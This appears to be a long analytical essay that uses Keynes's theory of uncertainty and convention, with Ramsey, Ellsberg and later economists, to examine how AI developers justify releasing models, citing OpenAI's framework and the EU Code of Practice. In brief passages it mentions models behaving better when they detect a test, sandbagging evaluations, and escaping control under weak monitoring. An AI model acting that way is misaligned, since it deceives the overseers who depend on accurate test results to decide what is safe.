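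More evidence doesn't always narrow the range of possibilities. Keynes imagines a quantity that could be any whole number from 5 to 9, with 5 the most likely. New evidence then rules out 6 and 7, which adds to the weight of evidence but leaves the remaining probability more spread out than before. Similarly, if testers found that a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, they would know more about the model but be less able to say how it will behave in use.

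Keynes was unsure that weight had much practical importance, and he saw no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence, so his account doesn't tell a developer how much weight to wait for before release. The standard method is to calculate what further evidence is worth, but this requires a probability of the kind that the developer lacks. In the earlier example, two analysts put the risk at 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Suppose that a test could show which of them was right. If it confirmed the lower figure, the developer would release and gain 0.9 units. Otherwise it would hold back and gain nothing. The test would be worth 0.45 units to a developer that gave the analysts equal credence, but only 0.09 to one that gave the lower figure a 10% chance.

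### From missing numbers to missing expected values

Keynes's theory supports an argument against treating every release as a calculation:

1. Some evidence fixes no numerical probability for a conclusion.
2. A belief should be no more precise than the evidence for it.
3. An expected value needs a numerical probability for each outcome.
4. So for some choices, the evidence supports no expected value.

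An opponent of the first premise could appeal to what Keynes called the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities are equally probable when there is no reason to prefer one to another. But the resulting probabilities depend on how someone lists the possibilities. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 1/2. If the list is "biological catastrophe", "cyber catastrophe", "loss of control" and "no catastrophe", the chance is 3/4, even though the evidence is the same. The principle works much better with dice, because the six faces are alike in every way that matters.

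The second premise is easier to doubt. Someone who has to act can safely pick a precise number for convenience, as a builder rounds a measurement, only if every number within the margin of error would lead to the same decision. If some of those numbers would justify release and others would justify holding back, the decision depends on which number the person picks, and the evidence gives no reason to pick one over another.

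The conclusion also applies only to some cases because, as with the two analysts, the lack of a single probability affects the decision only when the range that the evidence allows includes the break-even probability. For those cases, decision theorists have proposed rules that use a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

### The objection from betting

The philosopher Frank Ramsey thought belief was easier to measure than Keynes supposed. In *Truth and probability*, an essay written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) proposed to measure belief by the odds a person would accept. Someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains believes in rain to degree 0.3. Ramsey set out conditions for consistent choice and derived the laws of probability from them.

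Inconsistent bettors can lose money whatever happens. If someone pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't, they spend $1.20 and collect $1 either way. The broker at Lloyd's profited from the same arithmetic. The American statistician L. J. Savage later built a full theory of choice on this approach. If a person's preferences meet his conditions, they act as if maximising expected value, measured in utility (how much an outcome matters to them), with a single probability for each event. The economist Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected Knight's distinction altogether.

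This is a serious objection, because a release decision is a kind of bet. The safeguard in the earlier example reduces the gain from release by 0.2 units and halves the probability of catastrophe. A developer who adds it acts as if the probability without it is above 1 in 250,000. If the developer then releases the model, it acts as if that same probability is below 1 in 62,500, since otherwise the remaining risk would outweigh the remaining gain of 0.8 units. Together, the two decisions imply a range whose ends differ by a factor of four, although the developer may never have mentioned a number.

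The inference works only if the developer chooses by expected value. If it added the safeguard because its policy required it, and released the model because a competitor had just released one, the number inferred from those two choices would not describe the developer's beliefs.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg found choices that don't fit any set of probabilities. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) discusses situations in which many reasonable people don't follow Savage's conditions for rational choice and don't wish to. EconPort, a website for teaching economics, describes a version of one such situation in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

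| Bet | Balls that win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Offered the first two bets, many people prefer red. Offered the last two, many of the same people prefer black or yellow. Each time they take the bet whose chance they know, which seems sensible enough. But suppose that they had a probability *b* for black and *y* for yellow. Preferring red to black means that

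1/3 > *b*

and preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that

*b* + *y* > 1/3 + *y*

Subtracting *y* from both sides gives *b* > 1/3. Since *b* can't be both greater and smaller than 1/3, no value of *b* fits both choices. Dislike of risk doesn't explain them either. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so anyone who would rather have $100 than nothing should take the bet they think is more likely to win.

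These people violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each pair of bets, drawing a yellow ball has the same result whichever bet the person takes, so Savage held that yellow should not influence the choice. His defenders can call the common choices a mistake that people should correct once they see it, like an error in arithmetic.

They also have a neat argument. Suppose that the bettor may pick either black or yellow, and tosses a coin to decide. With *k* black balls in the urn, the chance of winning is

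1/2 × *k*/90 + 1/2 × (60 − *k*)/90 = 1/3

whatever *k* is. So the bettor can turn the unknown chance into a known one, exactly as good as red, and has no reason to pay extra for the bet on red. But this works only because black and yellow are mirror images. A developer with an uncertain model has no second bet that wins in exactly the cases where the first one loses.

Ellsberg describes the behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and says a simple decision rule can account for it. His example doesn't prove that the common choices are rational, but it does show that a careful person's choices may reveal no probabilities. Anyone inferring a probability from a developer's conduct first has to show that the developer chooses as Savage's theory requires.

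### Uncertainty in regulation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends Knight's distinction for government regulators, who must act on pandemics and new technologies before good data exist. He agrees with Friedman that choices can imply probabilities, but notes that one could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, and that this doesn't show the dogs never face real uncertainty. He sees no basis on which a Bayesian, someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them on evidence, could say whether the right probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

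He considers complete uncertainty rare, though he thinks some current problems may involve it. Regulators can often give a range, such as "above 1% but below 5%", which he calls bounded uncertainty. If the range is narrow enough, it hardly differs from a known risk.

A Bayesian can object to giving a range instead of a single probability. The limits of a range such as 1% to 5% are also numbers, and somebody has to explain why the upper limit isn't 4% or 8%. If people can justify the limits, perhaps they can also judge which values within them are more plausible, and use those judgments to calculate a weighted average. Someone who refuses to give a single probability still has to act, and their choice may depend on an unstated one that nobody else can examine.

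There is good reason to ask people for numbers, but not to treat every number as well founded. Averaging over a range requires weights, and if the evidence doesn't favour any particular weights, choosing them is also a guess. A sensible compromise is to write down the number with the evidence for it, and to check whether the decision would change if a different number allowed by the same evidence were used.

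### Three questions about an AI model

Developers do face some questions that look like Knight's insurable risks. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests through a filter, and 10 get past it. The observed failure rate is 1%, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the rate stays the same over 10,000 requests, the interval shrinks to between 0.8% and 1.2%. The developer can make the estimate about as precise as it likes by running more tests.

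The number applies to requests like those in the test, however. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone with ten attempts would get through about 10% of the time, but the skilled attackers in the *International AI Safety Report* succeeded about half the time. Such attackers learn from failure and change their approach, so the number doesn't apply to them. The developer can test them separately, but that test won't include an attacker who invents a new method next year.

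It is harder to measure how much a model helps novices in a biology laboratory. In a trial of 153 participants, reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the main outcome between those who had help from AI models and those who did not. A later estimate from the same trial was that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have cut success by about a quarter, raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without them, or had an effect somewhere in between.

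This estimate is imprecise. A trial with four times as many people, about 600, would roughly halve the interval's width in proportional terms. A bigger problem is that the trial tested a single task, while the danger depends on the whole project of making a weapon. Suppose that project took five such tasks in a row, with the same multiplier for each and independent chances of success. Multipliers of 0.74, 1.4 and 2.62 per task would then become 0.22, 5.4 and 123 for the whole project, a range that runs from a large hindrance to an enormous boost.

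The trial also used models from mid-2025, so a developer releasing a newer one has to guess how much the difference matters. No laboratory trial measures how many people want to make such a weapon, could get the materials and would escape notice. Better data can improve estimates of how much a model helps in the laboratory, but that doesn't turn them into a probability of mass deaths.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people would lose control of a successor more capable than any existing model. Tests on today's models are evidence about the successor only to the extent that it resembles them, and the worry is that it may differ in the abilities that matter. There is also no record of how similar successors turned out. The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups remained far apart after months of argument. One group may have reasoned badly, but one would also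 expect this disagreement if their shared evidence was not enough to determine a probability.

Some risks can be compared even when they can't be given numbers. A successor model is less likely to escape control with effective monitoring than without it, if everything else stays the same. A developer choosing between an old model and a new one rarely has such an easy comparison, because the new model may be both more capable and better monitored, and the evidence may not show which difference affects the risk more. Keynes described a similar conflict, in which a high barometer suggests fair weather but black clouds suggest rain. He thought it rational to let caprice decide whether to take an umbrella and waste no time on the debate, but the worst outcome of that decision is getting wet, not a catastrophe.

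## Keynes on how people act without probabilities

Unlike someone who takes an umbrella on a whim, a company that builds a railway has to explain its decision. Shareholders and lenders will ask why it expects the line to make a profit, and the evidence on that may be as mixed as the evidence on the rain. Keynes returned to decisions of this kind in the 1930s, when he was trying to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. He gave his most direct answer in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article replying to critics of his book *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, published the year before.

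### Three techniques for saving face

Keynes complained that earlier economists had written as if an actuary could work out every business risk. He allowed that roulette involves no uncertainty in his sense, life expectancy only a little, and the weather a moderate amount. But he wrote in 1937 that nobody could calculate the chance of a European war, the price of copper twenty years later, or how soon a new invention would be obsolete.

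This ignorance matters most when results are a long way off. Tymoigne, in *Expectations*, a reference article on Keynes's followers, points out that a manufacturer can forecast its sales over the next few months fairly easily, because it can keep correcting the forecast against recent results. It can't correct a forecast of what a factory will earn over its whole life until too late for the correction to be useful. An AI developer can use results to correct its forecasts about its filters, but not its forecasts about catastrophes.

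People still have to act. According to Keynes, they do their best to overlook their ignorance and behave as if they had "a good Benthamite calculation" behind them. (The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to judge actions by adding up the pleasures and pains they cause.) This is the expected-value sum again. Since nobody can actually do the sum, people need another way to look rational, and Keynes lists three techniques:

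1. They treat the present as a much better guide to the future than past experience shows it to be, and largely ignore changes whose nature they can't foresee.
2. They assume that existing opinion, as expressed in prices and current production, sums up future prospects correctly, and they accept it until something new and relevant turns up.
3. They consider their own judgement worthless, so they fall back on the judgement of others, who may know more, and try to do what the majority or the average does.

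Trusting opinion and copying behaviour are easy to confuse. A developer is trusting opinion if it releases a model because most researchers believe such models are safe, and copying behaviour if it releases the model because three competitors have already released something similar, whatever researchers believe.

Copying others makes sense if they know more, but less so as more people do it. If nine companies out of ten release a model because others did, the ten releases reflect only one company's judgement, and a newcomer who counts them as ten separate opinions will greatly overestimate the support for release.

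### Why these judgements change suddenly

Keynes expected judgements of this kind to hold steady for a while and then change suddenly, because they rest on so little. People who believe something on good evidence usually give it up only for better evidence, but those who believe it because others do have little reason to keep believing it when the others begin to doubt. In his book, Keynes described how trivial facts could move share prices. People said, for example, that shares in American ice companies sold for more in summer, when profits were high, although every buyer knew the profits were seasonal.

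Suppose five companies sell similar models and watch one another. Company A will withdraw its model after any minor incident. B will withdraw if one other company has, C if two have, D if three have and E if four have. A minor incident would then lead all five companies to withdraw their models. If B had waited for two withdrawals instead of one, only A would have withdrawn. The incident is the same in both cases, so nobody could predict from the incident alone whether one model would be withdrawn or all five.

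The change may also come later than it should. *Are conventions solutions* (Bessis, de Larquier and Latsis, 2019) describes the work of a French school of economists on how shared practices become routine. Repeated success makes people more confident in a practice and less inclined to examine it, so they tend to play down problems when they appear. One would therefore expect everybody to ignore warning signs for a period and later to react to them.

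Keynes thought that investors want to hold money when confidence fails, and that the interest they demand for parting with it measures how uneasy they are. An AI developer's closest equivalent to holding money is withholding a model, but no market shows outsiders how much reassurance the developer would need to release it.

### The persistence assumption and animal spirits

The book's twelfth chapter deals with long-term expectations, such as what a copper mine or an Atlantic liner will earn in ten years. Keynes observed that investors know very little, and sometimes nothing, about these returns. They tacitly agree on a convention of assuming that the present state of affairs will continue unless there are "specific reasons to expect a change". They don't really believe this, since they know from experience that long-term investments seldom turn out as first expected.

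The convention makes an exception only for specific reasons to expect a change, so the burden of proof falls on whoever expects one. A report that a particular model got past its access controls last week would count as a specific reason. The fact that AI models have repeatedly turned out more capable than forecasters expected would not, because it is only a general reason for doubt.

Shareholders can accept such a convention because they can sell. As long as they trust it to hold, they need to worry only about news in the near future. Keynes thought this could make an investment look reasonably safe over one short period after another. But shareholders also have to consider what other investors will pay. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth 30 but expects the market to price it at 20 in three months. Keynes thought it would not be sensible to pay 25 for it now.

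Keynes compared professional investors to readers entering a newspaper competition. Each reader picks the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks are closest to the average choice of all entrants. To win, a reader has to guess what the others will guess. Fund managers face a further pressure, because committees and boards regard anyone who departs from average opinion as rash. Keynes wrote that it is better for a manager's reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

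A developer about to release a model is more like the old-fashioned owner who built a factory and was stuck with it than like a shareholder. The developer can't sell its part in the consequences the next morning, and the risk of a catastrophe has no market price that it could treat as a correct summing up. Keynes thought such owners had never relied on a precise calculation of profit, and that their businesses were partly a lottery.

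Keynes thought that most decisions whose full consequences take a long time to appear come from "animal spirits", a spontaneous urge to act rather than do nothing. In his view, business relied on exact calculation only a little more than an expedition to the South Pole did. He said a company only pretends to itself that it is acting on its prospectus, the document that presents a venture to investors, even when the prospectus is candid and sincere. Without animal spirits, he thought, enterprise would fade away, because no one would start a venture on the basis of calculation alone.

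Animal spirits, the urge to act, explain why a company wants to release a model at all, and conventions explain how it comes to regard the danger as acceptable. Keynes also warned against concluding that irrational psychology governs everything. He thought that expectations are often steady, and that people calculate where they can and fall back on whim, sentiment or chance only where they can't.

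### Conventions, habits and rules of thumb

Keynes never defined "convention". The economist Robert Sugden, whom Bessis and colleagues quote, calls a practice a convention if part of the answer to "Why does everyone do this?" is "Because everyone else does", and if people could equally have settled on something different. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, because people would do both whatever others did.

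The best-known definition comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who published it in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regular way of behaving in a recurring situation is a convention in a group if five conditions hold and it is common knowledge in the group that they do:

1. Everyone behaves in this way.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
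4. Everyone prefers that all should conform, as long as at least all but one do.
5. There is some alternative, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer all to follow as long as at least all but one followed it.

Driving on the right meets all five. Each driver wants to keep right because the others do, and would want to keep left if the others kept left. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

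The techniques that Keynes described fit this definition badly. Bessis and colleagues point out that Lewis's conventions are solutions. Once everybody drives on the right, nobody has to wonder which side the next car will be on. Keynes's conventions leave the uncertainty in place, and an investor who assumes that a share price won't change still doesn't know what the mine will earn. In a stock market, the assumption can keep the price steady for a time if enough people share it, but developers can't make a model safe by all assuming that it is.

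The fourth condition is also a problem, because a developer that releases because its rivals do would probably prefer them to hold back so that it could win their customers. But that condition may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sugden's argument that a custom of leaving things with whoever already has them could last, even though each person would rather that everyone else always gave way. A looser definition suits Keynes better, in which a convention is any shared way of judging or acting that people follow largely because others do.

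Suppose that a company always waits two weeks between its last safety test and a release. There are several possible reasons:

- It compared the costs and benefits of different waiting times, and two weeks came out best. This is a calculation.
- It has always waited two weeks, and nobody remembers why. This is a habit.
- It adopted two weeks as a simple rule that usually leaves enough time for problems to surface. This is a rule of thumb, which the company could follow if it had no competitors at all.
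- Two weeks is what companies in the industry do, and it would switch to three if they did. This is a convention.

These categories overlap at the edges. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that even a single person can have conventions. In its example, a woman who takes a pill during the night tips over the bottle so that she will know in the morning that she took it. She could just as well have used an upright bottle to mean this, so the signal is arbitrary, and it coordinates her earlier and later selves. The philosopher Andrei Marmor had denied that one person could have a convention, arguing that people know their own past actions in a way they don't know other people's. But people do forget, and if the woman's signal counts as a convention, so do many habits. A developer can still usefully ask whether it would act differently if its competitors did.

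### Whether conventions are reasonable

Readers of Keynes disagree about whether he thought conventions were sensible or merely comforting, and his writing supports both views. In *The General Theory* (1936), he says that it would be foolish to give great weight to very uncertain matters, so it is reasonable to rely on facts one is fairly sure of, even if they are less relevant. In his 1937 article "The General Theory of Employment", he mocks "pretty, polite techniques" made for the boardroom.

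The economist George Shackle took the mockery seriously. Bessis and colleagues quote his view that businesspeople deliberately deceive themselves by treating their investment decisions as if they rested on knowledge, and that their confidence is fragile because they half know they are doing this. Davis (1997), in *J. M. Keynes on History and Convention*, groups Ted Winslow with Shackle because Winslow connected conventional behaviour with Keynes's interest in Freud.

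Others find conventions defensible. Davis reports that Tony Lawson regards following a convention as a rational strategy, and conventions as an important kind of social knowledge. Anna Carabelli sees them as practical techniques for people with limited knowledge, and Rod O'Donnell sees them as a weak form of rationality. Lawson's view has some appeal, because a newcomer to a trade who can't calculate the best course will often do well to copy established firms. Their practices may contain lessons that nobody has written down.

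Davis thinks it is a mistake to begin by asking whether conventions are rational. He describes them as judgements that depend on one another, because each investor forms an opinion partly by guessing what the others think. The resulting confidence is shared, so it can grow or collapse without anyone reasoning badly. James Crotty's essay *Are Keynesian Uncertainty and Macrotheory Compatible?* links decision-making by convention to what he calls conditional stability, which lasts as long as people trust the conventions and institutions around them.

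Paul Davidson's work makes Lawson's position harder to hold in some cases. Davidson, an American follower of Keynes, argued that past frequencies are a guide to the future only if the process is "ergodic", meaning roughly that its long-run averages stay the same however events unfold. He thought a roulette wheel is ergodic but an economy is not. Shackle had already given one reason, which is that some decisions, which he called crucial, permanently change the situation in which people make later ones. Tymoigne gives business investment as an example, and the release of a very capable model could be another. If the release changes what attackers can do, the quiet years before it are weak evidence about the years after it.

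Davidson's objection to calculations based on past records also applies to the persistence assumption, since both project the past forward. It doesn't explain how people choose when neither is reliable. According to Tymoigne, David Dequech's answer is that long-term expectations also depend on animal spirits, creativity and how people perceive the uncertainty. An entrepreneur can therefore go against the prevailing convention, so uncertainty alone doesn't force a company to copy its rivals. In *A Behavioural Perspective on Keynesian Decision Theory*, Jones goes further and argues that Keynes's views on rationality are critically flawed. He would combine what remains of them with behavioural economics, which studies how people actually decide.

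Part of this dispute comes from confusing whether a convention is correct with whether it is reasonable to follow. Someone with nothing better to go on can reasonably follow a mistaken convention, just as a driver in thick fog may sensibly follow the lights of the car in front and still end up in a ditch. Lawson's defence also depends on other people knowing something the follower doesn't. It is strong for an apprentice who copies an experienced firm, but much weaker for a developer that copies a rival with the same tests, the same short history and no more experience of catastrophes.

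In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the British economists John Kay and Mervyn King agree with Keynes that many important probabilities don't exist, and they object to inventing them. But they think people can do better than fall back on convention. They advise decision-makers to begin by asking "What is going on here?" and to work out a reference narrative, a realistic story of how a plan is supposed to go. Other people should then challenge the story, and the decision-makers should prefer plans that would survive if the story proved wrong.

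A company's story about a release might be that attackers will try certain methods, that its filters will stop most of them, and that staff will notice the rest in time. Under Keynes's convention, the company would believe this until someone gave a specific reason not to. Kay and King would have the company look for such reasons before the release, which seems a clear improvement. But their method provides no formula for choosing between two stories that both survive criticism, and if everyone involved shares a false belief about the model, nobody will think to challenge it.

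### Signs of a Keynesian justification

If developers decide as Keynes described, five signs should appear in the way they justify a release.

The easiest of these to recognise is an appeal to continuity. The company argues that earlier models caused no catastrophe, or that attackers and safeguards will stay much as they are, and expects critics to show why this release is different. If it has tested the new model and found the same abilities as in the old one, that is ordinary evidence and not particularly Keynesian.

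A company may also treat current opinion as settling the question, by citing what experts or regulators now believe. Here too, the evidence behind the opinion matters. "Most researchers think this is safe" reports an opinion without giving evidence, such as an account of how researchers attacked the model for six weeks and how their attacks failed.

Conformity with rivals is harder to interpret. A company may point out that competitors have released similar models or use the same safeguards. This can be a good argument, because a competitor's release may reduce the marginal risk of the company's own. The company is conforming in Keynes's sense when it treats competitors' releases as sufficient reason to go ahead, without explaining how they affect the danger.

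A company can use risk estimates to justify a decision it has already made. One way to check is to see whether the decision changes when an estimate does. A company that relied on the calculation would hold the model back once its risk estimate rose above the break-even probability. If it raised the acceptable limit and released the model anyway, the estimate had never affected its decision.

The last sign is an abrupt shift by several companies at once. By itself this proves little, since the same news can be relevant to all of them. After OpenAI's July 2026 incident, every developer with a similar test environment had reason to check its own. A Keynesian shift would be larger than the evidence justifies. For example, companies with quite different models and safeguards might all adopt the same restriction within weeks, after an incident that revealed nothing about most of them.

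### Three rival explanations

Other explanations could account for some of the same behaviour. A developer might actually calculate, using private estimates of gains, losses and probabilities. It might follow its commercial interest and look for arguments afterwards. Or it might rely on an engineering argument, as the builder of a bridge does by showing that each part can bear its load. In AI this would be a safety case, a structured argument that one particular system is safe enough for a stated use. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

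| What to look at | Calculation | Commercial interest | Engineering argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The company estimates how conditions might change | The company mentions it when it favours release | The company tests whether the conditions it relies on still hold |
| Current opinion | It is one input among several | The company quotes favourable opinions | Experts review particular claims and tests |
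| Rivals' releases | They alter the gain and the marginal risk | They speed up release, because delay loses customers | They don't affect whether a safeguard works |
| Numbers | The decision changes at the break-even point | The company picks numbers that suit the launch | Failure rates belong to particular safeguards |
| Changes of course | Each company changes when its own estimate crosses its own limit | They follow revenue, costs and legal liability | They follow a failed test or a flaw in the argument |

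Commercial interest is the hardest of these to tell apart from convention, because a company that wants to release can use continuity, favourable opinion and its rivals' example to justify doing so. Suppose that a company following convention would cite its rivals 90% of the time, and a company following its interest would do so 80% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of convention only from 50% to about 53% after seeing the company cite its rivals.

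A case in which convention and profit favour different decisions is much more informative. A company might hold back a profitable model only because all its competitors were holding theirs back, although no customer, court or regulator would have penalised it for releasing the model. If a company following convention would do this 60% of the time and one following its interest 10% of the time, a single such case would raise the probability that the company follows convention from 50% to about 86%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a few decisions that sacrifice profit can be stronger evidence than a great many safety reports.

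The explanations can also be true together. A careful safety case may include a step that assumes next year's attackers will resemble this year's, so an engineering argument can contain a convention. A company's interests can also influence which conventions it finds convincing. According to Bessis and colleagues, Shackle thought that people's desires make their forecasts optimistic and that their fears lead them to ignore crucial parts of their situation.

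Most of the evidence about developers comes from documents they publish, which show how a company justifies a decision but not necessarily what caused it. A company could decide on impulse and then commission a thorough safety case. It could also decide on sound engineering grounds and describe the decision in conventional terms, because regulators and customers find those easier to accept. Even an honest account may not give the real cause, since Keynes thought that people could be sincere about a prospectus and still be moved by something else.

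Minutes and drafts from before a decision would be better evidence of why a company made it, but companies rarely publish them. The next best evidence is a case in which a company's stated rule required an expensive delay, because outsiders can see whether the company delayed. A rule that has never cost a company money is poor evidence that the company uses it to make decisions.

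## Release arguments that assume present conditions will last

A developer that calls a model safe to release is predicting how people will use it over the coming months or years. It can test the model today, but it can't test next year's attackers or uses that nobody has thought of yet. Any argument for release therefore has to treat some conditions as fixed. Four assumptions of this kind recur in what developers and regulators have written:

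1. The model will behave in use as it did in tests.
2. Attackers and defenders will stay about as capable as they are now.
3. The tools that people can already get elsewhere are a fair baseline for measuring the danger a release adds.
4. Safeguards that work now will keep working.

Relying on an argument that assumes present conditions will last is Keynesian only if the developer takes that assumption for granted. So it matters whether the developer gives evidence for the assumption, and whether it says beforehand what would change its mind.

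### Models too weak to be dangerous

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it had been confident that its earlier releases were safe because of its models' "own limitations". Tests had shown that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

The argument that a model is safe to release because it can't help anyone make a pathogen relies mostly on evidence. If the model lacks that ability, it matters much less who uses it or whether the filters work. The argument still assumes that no dangerous ability the tests missed will turn up in use. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do and promising to reassess its tests as needed.

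OpenAI also said that this argument would soon stop working, so it was not simply assuming that present conditions would last. It expected systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and concluded that it would have to rely on safeguards instead. By July 2025 the company was treating ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached the High level in biology (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in September 2026, 17 months after the framework appeared.

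The framework is less consistent about how much a clean record shows. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past releases an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards against events that have never happened. Yet an appendix of examples suggests that a developer could support the claim that a model has good values by showing that monitoring and user reports from earlier releases contain no significant evidence of unexpected failures. This argument assumes that the new model will behave like the earlier ones. The record is reasonable evidence if the new model resembles the old ones and does similar work, but much weaker evidence if the new model can act alone for days and the old ones could not.

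OpenAI suggests combining that record with attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and it describes the whole appendix as illustrative. It also recognises that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately do worse in tests than in real conditions. To address this, it proposes finding a test that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

### Comparison with an earlier model

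A developer can avoid much of the work of assessing a model by showing that it is no more dangerous than one already assessed. OpenAI uses this shortcut for models derived from an earlier one, such as a smaller model trained to imitate the original, a version of the original trained a little further, or a version whose weights are stored less precisely to make it cheaper to run. If the original was below the High level, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures "barring reason to believe" that its capabilities have increased significantly.

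The wording is very close to Keynes's "specific reasons to expect a change", and it likewise puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects one. OpenAI has fairly good grounds for the presumption in some cases. For example, storing a model's weights less precisely is unlikely to give it new abilities. The presumption is more doubtful when a model is trained further. When Wallace and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to be as dangerous as possible, its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable.

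The presumption doesn't cover new frontier models, and it ends if an update or a smaller copy turns out to be unexpectedly capable. But a developer that presumes capability hasn't increased may never run the test that would show it has.

The European Union has written a more detailed version of the same shortcut into its code for general-purpose AI, which developers may follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows a developer to compare a new model with a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if:

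- it was on the market before the Commission published the Code's safety chapter in July 2025, or it has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way the harm could occur, and if the new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date lightweight tests. In comparing scores, the developer may ignore a negligible margin of error and minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it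 has risen. The developer must leave enough safety margin to cover measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

Developers have fewer duties for a model that qualifies. They don't need to have independent outsiders evaluate it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They also don't have to publish summaries of their safety framework and their report on the model, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

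Siméon Campos, a researcher on AI risk management, calls the clause broad in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. He gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three sizes of Anthropic's Claude model, and releases them together. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar protection, it doesn't have to show Sonnet's safety from scratch. This seems a sensible use of the clause, because the models are released at the same time and under the same conditions.

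Comparison with an older model is a less reliable argument for release. Suppose a developer finds a model acceptable in 2025 and releases an equally capable one in 2027. Tests may correctly show that the two are alike, but if attackers have since learned to do more with such models, the risk from both may have become unacceptable. The Code requires the developer to consider any reasonable grounds for thinking so, but benchmark scores won't reveal those grounds, which concern the world outside the tests.

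A developer using the clause therefore has to give evidence that the new model resembles the reference, but it may be able to largely assume that the reference is safe. This is clearest for models that were on the market before July 2025, which can serve as references without the Code's full assessment as long as there are no reasonable grounds to doubt their safety. Under the Code, a reference model can later lose its status, and a developer that has relied on it then has a limited time to respond.

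### Learning from successive releases

If each model resembles the one before, the experience of releasing one should help a developer make the next one safe. OpenAI has argued this for years. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company said that it wanted to release successively more powerful systems and learn from running them, because a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is usually taken to mean AI that can do all mental work at least as well as people.)

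The reasoning is clearest in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. The company says that it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden break. On that view, a developer prepares by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, and OpenAI says that this is why it at first withheld GPT-2, its language model of 2019. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The case for releasing them runs roughly as follows:

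1. AI improves in steps small enough that each system is a good guide to the next.
2. Some problems appear only when people use a system in the real world.
3. Developers can correct those problems before they release a more powerful system.
4. So releasing each system makes the next one safer.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. OpenAI supports it by observing that models have grown steadily more useful, but offers no measurements in the post. Steady growth in usefulness also doesn't guarantee steady growth in danger. If an attack takes 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 95% about 36%. The success rate per step rises fairly smoothly from version to version, but someone who had watched only the first version would have seen almost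 no successful attacks.

The third premise requires the early failures to be small enough to recover from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction from AI, objects in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that they may not be. MIRI argues that if there is a decent chance that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone, people should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that. OpenAI had instead concluded from the same uncertainty that it should go ahead and learn on the way.

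OpenAI's post argues that theory alone won't reveal every problem and that researchers have to test real systems. That is a good reason to study a system under close control, but it doesn't show that releasing the system is safe. The case for learning by release is strong for failures that are frequent, visible and limited, such as a filter that lets through some requests it should block. It can't work for a failure so severe that there are no later releases in which to apply the lesson.

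OpenAI qualifies this argument in the same post. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might keep it in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had made. So OpenAI expects enormous change in the long run but small changes from one model to the next. Unlike Keynes's investors, who assume that the present state of affairs will last, it assumes that the present pace of change will continue.

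The post doesn't say how large a jump would refute that assumption. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* comes closer to naming an end point. It suggests that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as systems approach recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and uses those improvements to make more. But it leaves that question for later, and OpenAI doesn't commit to slowing down.

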